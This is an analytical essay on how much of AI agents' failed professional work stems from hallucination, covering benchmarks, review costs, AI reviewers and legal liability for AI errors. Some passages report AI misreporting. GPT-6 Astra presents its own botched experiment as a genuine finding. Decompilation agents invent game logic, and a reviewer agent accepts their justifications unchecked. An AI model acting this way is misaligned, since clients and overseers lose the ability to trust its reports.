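A reader's comment on *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) quotes a breakdown of failures on the Remote Labor Index, in which 45.6% were due to work below professional standard and another 35.7% to incomplete or malformed deliverables. These figures are second-hand and concern the agents of 2025, which could complete almost none of the projects, and either category could include some false statements. But as in the examples, most of the work failed because it was poor or unfinished.

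That result is weak evidence about professions that deal mainly in facts. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the designers chose projects whose output evaluators could judge by looking or listening. A ring or a tree-surgery advertisement gives a model little to hallucinate about, whereas almost every sentence of an audit report makes a factual claim.

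The results also don't fit the idea of compounding errors very well. If each hour of work carried the same risk of error, agents should fail more often on projects that took the freelancer longer. But the Center for AI Safety found that agents' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. Agents took minutes to finish some digital art that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music or playtest a game, which a skilled person can do quickly. On this kind of work, an agent's success seems to depend more on what the task involves than on how long it takes a person.

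A model that sorted the failures by cause would probably miss many of the faults that only show up when someone opens the files, although it would be much cheaper than human evaluators. The Center built an automated judge, tuned it on earlier models until its acceptance rate matched the human one, and then applied it to two newer models. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, when human evaluators had accepted 6.25%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, against 8.33%. It still ranked the models in roughly the right order. To notice the fake bathroom, a judge has to open the 3D file and inspect the shapes, and current agents are weak at operating that sort of software.

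### Office tasks with everything supplied

Models do far better on OpenAI's GDPval. Brand and Burnham describe its 1,320 tasks, drawn from 44 occupations, as mostly research and writing that took professionals an average of seven hours. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer prepares a quote from a price list and checks it against World Health Organization standards. Experts compare the model's work with a professional's and say which they prefer. By February 2026, they had preferred GPT-5.2 Pro's work on 60% of tasks and called 14% a tie, for a combined rate of 74%. The best rate on the Remote Labor Index at the time was 4%.

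GPT-5.2 Pro lost 26% of the comparisons, but we can't tell why from the win rate. An expert might reject a quote because it contained an invented price or because the spreadsheet was ugly. Brand and Burnham say they don't know how much OpenAI encouraged the experts to think like paying customers rather than judge superficial qualities. If the experts judged superficially, they may have missed some false statements, since finding a wrong price takes more effort than noticing a bad layout.

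Brand and Burnham mainly object that such tasks are too self-contained to indicate full automation. The model receives one fixed set of instructions and produces one set of files. It can't ask the client what they meant, and it doesn't have to know the company's policies or remember what happened with the same customer last year. GDPval also supplies only relevant information, and all of it except what the model is expected to find on the web. Brand and Burnham conclude that models with very high scores would change office work without replacing it. Professionals would spend less time carrying out tasks and more on planning, delegating and checking.

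This objection also applies to any count of failure causes. A test that gives the model all the context it needs can't record failures caused by missing context. If such failures are common in real workplaces, as they may have been in the Dutch hospital, hallucination will make up a larger share of failures on the test than at work.

APEX-Agents, a benchmark of 480 tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law, is somewhat more realistic. It places the relevant documents among duplicates, half-finished work and files about other clients. One task is to decide whether the data exposed in a breach count as personal under European privacy law, and the folder also contains privacy laws from other places. The best score in February 2026 was 30%, by Claude Opus 4.6. A model checks each answer against a list of facts it should contain. This check shows whether a fact is missing or wrong,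 but the score counts both the same way, so it can't be used to measure how much banking or consulting work fails because of hallucination either.

### One research institute's own work

In February 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested models on three tasks that its researcher Anson Ho regularly does. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes how the models failed at each. We can use these descriptions to consider whether the models would have succeeded if they had made no false statements.

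The first task was to rebuild an interactive website for an economic model with more than 40 parameters. Claude Code made a working site, but many of its predictions were very different from the original's, and it lacked a feature for comparing scenarios. The wrong predictions presumably came from programming errors rather than hallucination, though they would still have misled anyone who used the site.

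Hallucination played a larger part in the second task, an article about how well people had forecast AI progress. Claude Opus 4.5 gave an unsupported explanation of why forecasters had been wrong about cybersecurity. It also left out some of the survey questions and all the graphs, and put the description of the participants near the end. Ho gave it about 40 comments over two rounds. The second draft included graphs, but their text was in the wrong places, the prose was stiff and many inaccuracies remained. He concluded that he would rather start again.

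The third task was to copy a finished article from Google Docs to two websites. Claude had trouble copying and pasting. ChatGPT Atlas copied the main text successfully but made up the footnotes, even though the real ones were in the document. This was a clear source error and would have been embarrassing in print. ChatGPT also left out some footnotes and didn't use the website's footnote feature. Accurate footnotes would have brought the article closer to publishable, but Ho would still have had to finish it by hand.

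Two of the three tasks involved obvious hallucinations, but the models would not have completed any of the three even if those hallucinations had been removed. Three tasks chosen by one person are only anecdotal evidence, and Ho deliberately picked difficult ones. The models are also old now.

Epoch has since turned the idea into a regular evaluation. In October, Hong and colleagues reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met an average of 65% of the requirements that Epoch would set for an employee. The researchers considered every task a failure, because a manager would have rejected the work or sent it back. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement. For example, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still put too much information into its chart.

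One of Astra's failures is hard to classify. In a pilot experiment, it gave the models it was testing too small a token budget, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. This was a hallucination by the definition used here, because the finding was false and Astra stated it as though the data supported it. But the cause was poor judgement about an experiment. Better recall of facts or closer attention to a document wouldn't have prevented it, because Astra needed to consider whether its own set-up had caused the missing answers.

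Because of cases like this, the exact share of failures due to hallucination depends partly on how the term is defined. Someone who counts every false conclusion as a hallucination will find many more than someone who counts only invented facts. The broader definition is fairer to the client, who receives a false report either way, but it makes solving hallucination a much larger project that would include making models better researchers.

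Epoch now partly automates basic chart-making, which was part of one task. Hong and colleagues removed it from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart at the first attempt. Fable 5.1 still guesses wrongly on most of the factual questions it can't answer from memory, but making a chart from supplied data requires little recall. Newer models have not yet met the required standard on the rest of the work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models in November and found that none met it.

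### Whether hallucination has stopped being the problem

Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship who writes about using AI, had early access to Claude Fable 5.2. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he writes that the model's weaknesses are "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". He asked it to recreate a demanding literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. It built a website covering 35 major works and annotated the poems with what Auden had written about them. Mollick checked the site himself and with other advanced models, and found no major errors.

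The faults Mollick did find were matters of taste. The first version was accurate but dull, and the second was a children's game about ringing bells. Fable 5.2 corrected each fault within minutes of being told about it, but identified none of them unprompted. It also still made some unsupported claims. When Mollick asked why a poem's rhythm or wording mattered, it gave confident interpretations without considering what Auden had said on the subject.

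On Harvey's legal tasks, Fable 5.2 made three material hallucinations for every four pieces of work. Its work on the Auden site may have seemed more accurate partly because it had used separate agents to compare its claims with the sources. Mollick also had no answer key or panel of judges looking for false statements, so he could have missed some. His experience is good evidence that a capable user now notices problems of taste before problems of fact, but weaker evidence that the problems of fact have gone, because they are easy to overlook.

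### Where removing hallucination would help most

In the San Francisco study of discharge summaries, false statements (hallucinations and inaccuracies) made up about 40% of GPT-4 Turbo's errors and about 53% of the physicians'. The rest were omissions. Without its false statements, the model would have averaged fewer errors per summary than the physicians, 1.75 against 1.82. But nearly all of the most dangerous errors were omissions, so a hospital would gain more safety from a model that left out less.

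Open-ended research seems to have the least to gain from fixing hallucination. The agents that Kapoor and colleagues tested worked for six days on questions from two unpublished papers, with thousands of dollars of computing power, and did all the engineering without help. They misjudged what was good enough to publish, responded unimaginatively when the research design proved inadequate, and failed to back out of dead ends. They also managed their resources badly and drifted from their instructions. None of these failures is a false statement, though an agent that misjudges its results will often misreport them.

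Eliminating hallucination would likely help most in work that consists mainly of looking things up and reporting them correctly, because an answer that addresses the question and contains nothing false has few other ways to fail. Legal research questions are the best-documented example, and checking citations or answering customers' questions about a policy should be similar.

For much of the economy, nobody yet knows how much work fails because of hallucination, because the main benchmark scores don't separate the causes of failure. These scores include GDPval's win rates across 44 occupations and the APEX-Agents results for banking and consulting. The share is easier to measure within a firm than with a benchmark, because the firm already employs people who reject drafts. For each rejected draft, the reviewer could record whether correcting the false statements alone would have made it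 acceptable. After a hundred or so rejected drafts, the firm would know roughly how much a model that never hallucinated would be worth to it.

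## Whether checking costs less than doing the work

A firm that uses a model to write its memos pays for the drafts, for someone to check them, and for any mistakes the checker misses. A person's drafts cost more but contain fewer mistakes. The figures below are invented to show how these costs combine.

| Quantity | Symbol | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a person doing the task | h | $400 |
| Person's error rate | q | 3% |
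| Cost of the model doing the task | a | $10 |
| Model's error rate | p | 20% |
| Cost of reviewing the model's work | v | $100 |
| Share of errors the review catches | d | 80% |
| Cost of redoing a task after a caught error | r | $400 |
| Cost of an error that nobody catches | L | $2,000 or $20,000 |

Out of every 100 memos, the model gets 20 wrong. The reviewer catches 16 of those, a person rewrites them at $400 each, and the other four go out. The average cost per memo is then:

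| Method | Formula | L = $2,000 | L = $20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | h + qL | $460 | $1,000 |
| Model, unreviewed | a + pL | $410 | $4,010 |
| Model, reviewed | a + v + pdr + p(1 − d)L | $254 | $974 |

When a missed error costs $2,000, the model is cheaper than the person even without review, and review makes it cheaper still. At $20,000, the unreviewed model costs four times as much as the person, and the reviewed model is only $26 cheaper than the person.

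### The price of a mistake

Unreviewed work from the model costs no more than the person's work as long as the model's error rate is at or below

q + (h − a)/L

That limit is 22.5% when a mistake costs $2,000 and about 5% when it costs $20,000. As mistakes get more expensive, the limit falls towards the person's own error rate of 3%, but never below it, because the person's mistakes get more expensive too. So a firm that already sends out its staff's work unreviewed has no financial reason to wait for a model that never errs.

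The firm may still have good reason to keep a reviewer. Each error the reviewer catches saves the firm L but costs it r, so review pays for itself when pd(L − r) is greater than v. In the example, the firm should stop reviewing only if the model's error rate is below 7.8% for $2,000 mistakes, or below 0.64% for $20,000 ones. This limit falls towards zero as mistakes get more expensive. Suppose a model is wrong 5% of the time and a mistake costs $20,000. Without review, each task costs the firm $1,010 on average, about the same as having a person do it. With review, it costs $326.

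The claim that developers must solve hallucination first is therefore nearly right for expensive work that nobody checks. But when the stakes are high, it can be worth paying someone to review the work long after it has stopped being worth paying someone to write it.

The example favors the model by assuming that redone work is always right. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) uses a similar setup in which the person who redoes a task can also fail. If redone memos had the person's usual 3% error rate, the reviewed model would cost $1,070 at the higher stakes, which is more than the person would cost.

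The example also assumes that nobody reviews the person's work. If the same $100 review caught 80% of the person's errors, the person's total cost when a mistake costs $20,000 would fall from $1,000 to $630. The model would then have to cut its error rate from 20% to about 12% to match that. But the 3% error rate assumed for the person may be too low. At 8%, the rate of major errors in medical writers' quotations, an unreviewed person would cost $2,000, about twice as much as the reviewed model.

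These error rates include omissions and poor judgement as well as false statements. Eliminating hallucination would lower *p* only slightly for a model like GPT-6.2 Astra, which fails most legal tasks for other reasons.

### How much a human check is worth

The price of review in the example is realistic for some office work. OpenAI's researchers estimated that paying an expert to assess a GDPval task cost roughly a quarter as much as paying one to do it. But those experts were judging which piece of work was better, and finding every wrong figure in a report could take longer. When a mistake costs $20,000, the reviewed model loses its advantage over the person if review costs more than $126.

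It is harder to defend the assumption that the reviewer catches 80% of errors. The people in the experiment that Illingworth described did far worse, at 36.7% alone and 20.6% with an AI assistant. Using those rates in the example gives very different results:

| Share of errors caught | Cost when L = $2,000 | Cost when L = $20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | $254 | $974 |
| 36.7% | $393 | $2,671 |
| 20.6% | $444 | $3,302 |

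In the bottom row, reviewing the cheaper work costs more than it saves, since the unreviewed model costs $410. At the higher stakes, review still saves money over sending everything out unread, but having a person do the work is much cheaper than either. The reviewer has to catch at least 79% of errors for the reviewed model to match the person. A different task or better-trained reviewers could change the catch rate, so a firm should measure its own before relying on one.

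A reviewer can fail to suspect an error, suspect it but not look it up, or look it up and use the wrong answer anyway. In a review article described by the economic consultancy Analysis Group (2026), Laura O'Laughlin, Simon Blanchard and Aaron Garvey separate scepticism, verification and reliance, which they say researchers often confuse. The article is about consumers who take advice from chatbots, but the distinction is useful to employers too. A warning that "AI can make mistakes" may make staff more sceptical without giving them time to verify anything.

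People may also over-rely on AI most where checking matters most. Huang and colleagues cite research in which people relied more on AI advice for harder and less predictable tasks, even when the AI was less accurate on them. Time pressure and complexity also weakened people's checking.

Malinga (2026) reports in *‘Cognitive surrender’ fuels AI hallucinations* that Willy Seyama, founder of the start-up Orkestra, uses "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer instead of reasoning for oneself. Seyama thinks people who do this become less inclined to verify information. He is developing a product that checks AI-written content, and he offers the idea as a warning, not an experimental result.

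Huang and colleagues show that even a careful worker who judges the AI accurately may have good reason not to check its work. Checking takes the worker's time and effort, but the employer bears most of the loss from a missed error. In their worked example, the AI succeeds on 65% of tasks and the worker on 75%. Some workers of average efficiency are too poor at spotting errors for checking to be worth the effort. With the paper's figures, handing the task to the AI unchecked raises such a worker's payoff from 2.0 to 3.1, because it saves effort, but lowers the employer's from 6.75 to 4.9.

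The model also predicts abrupt changes in how much workers delegate. For a given amount of checking, the worker's payoff rises or falls steadily with the share of work delegated, so the best choice is to delegate either everything or nothing. A small improvement in the AI can therefore lead a worker to switch from doing every task by hand to delegating all of them. An employer who watched only the AI's success rate could see it improve while the quality of the finished work got worse. Real workers probably change their habits more gradually, but the conflict of interest doesn't depend on how fast they change.

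Sometimes a colleague ends up doing the checking. In September 2025, researchers at the coaching company BetterUp and Stanford's Social Media Lab gave the name "workslop" to AI-generated work that looks good but lacks the substance to move a task forward. In their survey of 1,150 full-time US employees, 40% said they had received some in the past month, and respondents reported spending almost two hours dealing with each instance. At $50 an hour, that is about $100, the same as the review in the example, but the sender's manager may notice only that the draft was quick and cheap.

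This survey is weak evidence about the size of the problem. Respondents had to remember how long they had spent, and people can misjudge how AI affects their working time, as the developers did in the trial that Feigh cites. Respondents also often had to guess whether a colleague had used AI. People sent each other bad work before chatbots existed, and the survey didn't measure how much of that older bad work the AI-generated kind replaced, or how much time AI saved the senders. BetterUp may also have a commercial interest in the findings, because it sells coaching to employers.

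### Work that a machine can check

The comparison changes when a program can check the work. Suppose a check costs almost nothing and catches every error, and the model tries again after each failure. With a 20% error rate, it needs an average of 1.25 attempts, so each finished task costs $12.50. Even if the model hallucinates on one attempt in five, no false statements reach a client, so the cost of a missed error no longer matters.

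Mathematical proof comes closest to this ideal. Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. In October 2026, the company Axiom Math released a Lean version of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

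Reading the Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups at a line a second, eight hours a day, would take more than four years. Nobody has to read all of it to check the logic, because Lean's kernel, the part of the program that verifies proofs, checked every step, as Cureton, Ilin and colleagues note in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. If an agent invented a step, the kernel would reject it however convincing it sounded. People still have to check that the definitions and the final theorem, a tiny fraction of the text, mean what mathematicians intend, since the kernel would also accept a correct proof of the wrong statement.

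The work also exposed errors in the human proof. Most were minor, but Axiom lists 34 noteworthy deviations from the published record that it had to resolve. The Lean proof takes a different route from one published argument concerning the Unbalanced Group Theorem. In this case, machine checking made the agents' work more reliable than a proof that specialists had written and reviewed.

Rebuilding the source code of old video games is another example. Decompilation turns a game's machine instructions back into code that people can read. According to TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids*, most recent projects aim for code that compiles to a byte-for-byte copy of the original file. An agent can run that comparison for hours without anyone checking its work. Koebler (2026), in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, reports that one community closed because AI had made the work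 too easy. AI did not do all of this alone, though, since many projects built on five or six years of work by volunteers, according to TechSpot.

Maurice Heumann's project to decompile a popular first-person shooter with AI agents, described in *500+ Billion Tokens Later* (2026), shows what can happen without such a check. In the first month, three agents wrote code and a fourth reviewed it. They got through about 80% of the game, and the decompiled version started, showed its menu and loaded maps. The code was very readable, but the agents had used incorrect data types, removed some game logic as unnecessary and invented some of their own.

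Heumann blames the lack of an objective definition of "correct". The agents were also supposed to modernise the game, so the reviewer could not tell a deliberate change from a mistake. When a worker agent wrote a comment justifying a change, the reviewer accepted the justification instead of comparing the code with the original. Heumann concluded that the agents needed an automated check that would pass or fail each function. According to Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens*, the game is the 2009 *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2*, and 83% of its functions now match the original byte for byte.

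Some professional work has parts like this. A program can check whether a cited case exists, whether an invoice matches an order, or whether the figures in a table add up to the total. A firm could let a model do these parts and retry until its output passes. But a case that exists may not support the argument, and a table with the wrong costs in it can still add up correctly. A firm that treats a narrow check as a complete one will overestimate *d*.

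The cost of checking also depends on how long a mistake takes to show. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the cost of automating a task separately from the cost of verifying it, and includes faster feedback among the ways to make more work verifiable. A program that crashes today is cheap to test, but a flaw in a contract clause may not show until it loses a client money in a dispute six years from now, which makes the clause expensive to test even if a model can write it in seconds.

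### Work that experts have to judge

No program can establish whether a research proposal is worth pursuing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether a model prefers the same AI safety proposals as experienced researchers. The researchers scored the proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals on which a researcher was confident and the scores were far apart. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, while another human expert would agree on an estimated 77%.

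Choosing at random would score 50%, and each model's score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so Fable 5 may be little better than chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance despite being among the strongest models on general tests of agents. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, when both proposals answered the same question, models gave too much weight to how well each one answered it.

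The human figure is also a reason for caution about expert review. Before the discussions and the filtering, researchers' estimated agreement was only 53%. Some disagreed about whether a technique would work, but other disagreements arose because somebody had misread a proposal. If a firm pays one expert to approve a model's research plans, a second expert might well reject them. The cost formula's *p* and *d* are therefore hard to define for such work, because people have to agree on what an error is before anyone can count how many a reviewer catches.

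### A second model as the reviewer

Most professional work is harder to check than a Lean proof and easier to check than a research proposal. No program can fully check a market report, but a second model can read one for a few cents. Whether that model can replace a human reviewer depends on how many errors it catches, how many false alarms it raises, and whether it misses the kinds of errors the first model makes.

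The most detailed evidence comes from *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026). Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers. The models found the first set of errors too easily, so he made subtler ones. He altered some passages and deleted others, including the explanation of how one study had calculated its main measure. Another model judged whether each reviewer's comments matched the planted errors. The table shows five of the 11 systems he compared.

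| Reviewer | Errors caught out of 100 | Total comments | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (high reasoning) | 71 | 512 | $0.30 |
| Refine.ink | 57 | 305 | about $50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (thinking) | 52 | 227 | $0.40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 | $0.03 |
| Reviewer3 | 30 | 125 | by subscription |

Suppose GPT-5.5 could review the memos in the earlier example at the same price and catch the same 71% of errors. If each mistake costs $2,000, the average cost would be about $183, less than the $254 with a human reviewer. If each mistake costs $20,000, the average would be about $1,227, more than using a human reviewer or having the person write the memo alone. On these assumptions, a cheaper reviewer that catches slightly fewer errors than a human is the better choice only when mistakes are fairly cheap.

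This calculation leaves out false alarms. GPT-5.5 made about 51 comments on each paper and found about seven of the ten planted errors. Some of the other comments may have been right, since the papers also had faults that weren't planted, but Litvak didn't measure how many. He says models are known to report errors that don't exist. If a person earning $50 an hour spent two minutes on each comment, sorting through them would cost $85 per paper, nearly as much as the $100 human review. Having the first model respond to every comment would avoid that cost, but the model might change things that were right.

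The models in that study are several months old, and newer ones may do better. Results from a year earlier were much worse. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025), researchers deliberately introduced errors into a table of data from ten sources and asked a model to check it. The model approved nine of the ten wrong publication dates and missed swaps of whole columns or rows. It also hallucinated evidence for some errors, citing specific pages as the source of text that the researchers had inserted at random.

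Models still miss some kinds of error that a careful reader should notice. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) reports relatively poor results for AI review systems on contradictions planted in papers, even though people who rated a sample of 50 found that 34% didn't fit well with the sentences around them. *Sherlock* (2025) compared methods of checking agents' work and found that the more expensive ones were not always more accurate. Redundant checks sometimes made results worse by introducing conflicting judgements.

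A reviewer can also report an error and approve the work anyway. *PaperAnchor* (2026) changed five numbers in a paper so that they contradicted the rest of it. More than nine in ten AI reviews of the altered paper quoted at least one of the wrong numbers, while about one in ten reviews of the original quoted the same values by coincidence. Yet the errors lowered the paper's score by less than 3.5 points out of 100. When the researchers removed all the experiments and tables, Claude Opus took off about six points, and the smaller Claude Haiku took off none. A firm that released any work scoring above 80 would let most of these errors through, even if its reviewer had mentioned them. It would do better to list the errors the review reports and require a correction for each.

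### When both models miss the same error

Litvak found that combining different systems greatly increased the number of errors caught. The general-purpose models together caught 91 of the 100 errors, and adding the two commercial review tools raised the total to 93. Running the same model three times found no additional errors. These results suggest that a firm wanting a second opinion should get it from a different model, contrary to Seyama's advice to use one model consistently and have it challenge its own output.

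But the systems' mistakes were far from independent, and all 11 missed the same seven of the 100 errors. If their mistakes had been independent, the chance of all 11 missing a given error would have been about one in 6,500, and together they would almost certainly have caught all 100. The seven missed errors were all omissions, such as the removal of a statement that the researchers had reported every measure and exclusion. Without that statement, readers can't rule out that the researchers reported only the results that suited them.

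Litvak didn't test human reviewers on the same papers, so we don't know how many of the seven a person would have caught, and people may not be good at noticing missing text either. But the result suggests that AI reviewers are better at finding false statements than omissions. Omissions caused nearly all the most dangerous errors in the San Francisco discharge summaries, so a hospital that used a second model to review summaries might remove many hallucinations and still leave most of the danger to patients.

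Tests with planted errors may also overstate how well AI reviewers catch hallucinations. Litvak chose what to change, whereas a hallucination is an error that a model generated itself. A second model may miss it because it is prone to the same error, just as the models that Kelly and colleagues tested often failed the same questions. The risk is greatest when both models answer from memory. A reviewer given the contract can compare the quotation with the text, even if both models make the same mistake about the law.

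The amount of overlap greatly affects costs. Leaving aside false alarms, suppose a mistake costs $20,000 and the firm in the example has GPT-5.5 check every memo before the human reviewer does. The model misses 29% of errors and the human misses 20%.

| Of the errors GPT-5.5 misses, the human also misses | Errors that get past both | Average cost per memo |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (independent) | 5.8% | $418 |
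| 50% | 14.5% | $759 |
| 69% (GPT-5.5 finds nothing the human would miss) | 20% | $974 |

In the last case, the AI check only adds its own 30 cents to the total cost, while in the first it cuts the total by more than half. The catch rates are the same in all three cases, so a firm can't work out how much a checker will save just from the vendor's claim that it finds 71% of errors.

A firm can estimate the overlap by planting errors in a few dozen old documents and giving the documents separately to the second model and to its usual reviewers. Some of these errors should be deletions, and some should be false statements that the firm's own model has made. The second model should receive the work without the first model's explanations, because similar explanations persuaded Heumann's reviewer to accept invented game logic.

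## Who answers for the mistakes

A firm that has measured its model's errors may find that sending some work out unread would save money, but the law can still forbid it. Many legal duties, which we can call liability duties, only make someone pay when a mistake does harm, and let that person decide how much checking is worthwhile. A review duty is stricter because it requires a person to check the work, or to supervise it closely enough to answer for it, even if the work turns out to contain no mistakes.

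The difference matters more as models improve. In the earlier example, the model wrote a memo for $10 and a person reviewed it for $100. If the model stopped making mistakes, a firm with only a liability duty could drop the review and pay $10 a memo, but a firm with a review duty would still pay $110. That is much less than the $400 cost of having a person write the memo, so a review duty does more to protect reviewers' jobs than writers'.

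### Companies that let a chatbot answer

In February 2024, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the best-known early case on a company's liability for its chatbot. The airline's chatbot had told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could apply for a bereavement fare after travelling, which the airline's policy did not allow. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages. PromptShelf, an online catalogue of hallucinations, lists the case as negligent misrepresentation.

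The tribunal did not require Air Canada to have an employee read the chatbot's replies. If one conversation in 1,000 led to an award of that size, the awards would cost the airline an average of 65 cents per conversation, probably less than paying someone to check every reply. A ruling like this makes a company liable for mistakes in unreviewed automated work but does not stop it from automating that work.

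A German court has since gone further. On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich granted an interim injunction against Google over its AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear with search results. Vetrugno explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that a summary had wrongly described a publishing house as running subscription scams, and that the court held Google directly liable. According to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), the court treated the summaries as Google's own content and rejected the argument that users should check the facts themselves. Google responded that the summaries are designed to "reflect" information already on the web.

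Unlike Moffatt, the publisher was not a customer who had acted on bad advice, so a company may also have to answer to the people its model describes. An injunction is harder to treat as a business cost than damages, because it orders the company to stop. But this injunction is interim, and a later ruling could reverse it.

### Professionals who have to check

The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, updated its guidance *Effective supervision* on 12 June 2026. The guidance tells firms to ensure that AI output receives "appropriate human review, scrutiny and professional judgement". An authorised individual, such as a solicitor, must keep ultimate responsibility for the service. The SRA says the guidance adds no new standards. The duty goes beyond liability for harm, because the SRA also says that a serious failure of supervision can lead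 to enforcement even if no client has been directly harmed.

The guidance does not require a solicitor to read everything. For broadly low-risk and standardised work, the SRA accepts that a supervisor might see only a small sample, as long as it includes work that the supervised person did not ask them to look at. For high-risk work, the supervisor might need some awareness of every file. In one of the SRA's fictional examples, a firm does a large volume of high-risk work and checks only a small sample because it considers reading every file unrealistic. The SRA would not accept this, and says a firm with such a business model should pay for enough supervision.

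These passages on sampling are about staff, and the SRA does not specify whether checking a sample can count as "appropriate human review" of AI output. If it can, a firm could send out most of its routine letters unread, and a solicitor would still be answerable for all of them. In another of the fictional examples, six paralegals advise clients from a template, the housing developer changes its standard lease, and nobody updates the template for more than five years. A model that had learned the old terms could make the same mistake in every letter, and a reviewer would catch it only by comparing a letter with the lease.

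The SRA is less flexible about court documents. Its warning notice of 17 August, *Misuse of AI* (2026), tells solicitors to make sure every case they cite is genuine, relevant and verifiable. It adds that AI has no legal personality, that relying on its output would be no defence, and that supervisors may also be in breach if a junior colleague's false citations reach a court. The SRA received 42 reports of potential AI misuse in the year to July 2026, according to the New Law Journal.

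American rules differ in how much checking they require. Under the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, as quoted by Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, the necessary level of verification depends on the tool and the task. That wording would let lawyers check less as tools improve. Florida's rule requires lawyers to verify every authority, whatever tool they used. The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, considered requiring lawyers to certify their use of AI and decided against it.

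The buyer of a specialist tool still bears the duty. In a Californian case in Charlotin's database, a lawyer whose filing cited an invented case explained that LexisNexis had marketed Lexis+ AI as providing "hallucination-free" citations. The parties later agreed to dismiss the case. In another case, a federal appeals court warned that even tools from trusted legal technology providers can produce errors.

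### What 2,184 court cases can show

Damien Charlotin's database is the main record of what happens when this checking fails. His own page listed 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026, and Vaquill puts the count at 2,184 on 10 October, an increase of about five cases a day. Fortune (2026) reports the same pace, up from two or three cases a month before he started the project in 2025.

Each entry in Charlotin's database is a decision in which a court or tribunal discussed the use of AI more than in passing and found, or implied, that a party had relied on hallucinated material. Most entries involve invented citations. Charlotin leaves out mere allegations, but he includes some decisions in which nobody confirmed that a party had used AI. He does not try to count fake citations that courts never discuss.

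Vaquill downloaded the data on 12 October and counted the American entries:

| American entries | Number |
|---|---|
| All | 1,492 |
| People representing themselves | 885 |
| Lawyers | 587 |
| Lawyers, with a professional sanction | 116 |
| Lawyers, with a fine or an order to pay costs | 158 |

About three in five entries come from people without a lawyer, who may have had nobody to review what the model wrote. Lawyers usually face fairly mild consequences. Only a fifth of their entries record a professional sanction, and where a lawyer had to pay, the median was $3,000 and the largest sum was $110,204.

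Courts are harsher when lawyers try to hide the problem. The lawyers in *Mata* submitted purported copies of the fake decisions, which ChatGPT had also generated, and the judge fined them and their firm $5,000. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, two law firms had to pay $31,100, but the individual lawyers escaped sanctions because they had admitted the error and tried to correct it. A New York judge recently imposed sanctions that ended the case, then ordered the lawyer responsible to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered his false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

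We can't tell from this how often AI-assisted filings contain invented citations. That rate is the number of filings with invented citations divided by the number of AI-assisted filings, and nobody knows either number. American entries involving lawyers rose from 207 in 2025 to 361 in the first nine months or so of 2026. Those 361 would be about one in 280 if lawyers used AI in 100,000 filings in those months, but about one in 28,000 if they used it in ten million. Nor can we tell from the increase whether the rate is rising. If AI-assisted filings tripled while the share with invented citations halved, the number with invented citations would still rise by half. The count can also rise just because judges and opposing lawyers have learned to look for them.

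Even with the right denominator, the lawyers' entries would give the combined error rate of the model and the lawyer, not the model's alone, because each entry records a hallucination that a lawyer failed to catch. The entries are better evidence about the duty to check. American lawyers were already responsible for what they filed, and these citations reached the courts anyway, so making someone answerable for the work doesn't ensure that anyone reads it carefully.

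### The Deloitte and KPMG reports

Consultants' reports have no opposing lawyer with a reason to check the footnotes. In December 2024 the Australian government hired Deloitte to review the computer system that automates penalties for welfare recipients, under a contract that CFO Dive values at about A$440,000. Chris Rudge, a welfare academic at Sydney University, read the published report, found that it cited works that did not exist, and alerted the media (Fortune, 2025).

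According to letters released by Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, a journalist sent the department a list of the report's errors on 22 August 2025. The report attributed two works to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed she had written neither. It also gave a real article the wrong title and used it to support advice about software design, although the article was about the conditions attached to welfare.

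Deloitte acknowledged that staff had used generative AI to format citations and summarise a legal case, and that this had probably contributed to the errors. The department had approved AI tools for analysing computer code, but it complained that Deloitte had not told it AI was behind the errors. It demanded the return of the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the contract's original value, and Deloitte refunded it. Deloitte corrected the report and stood by its findings.

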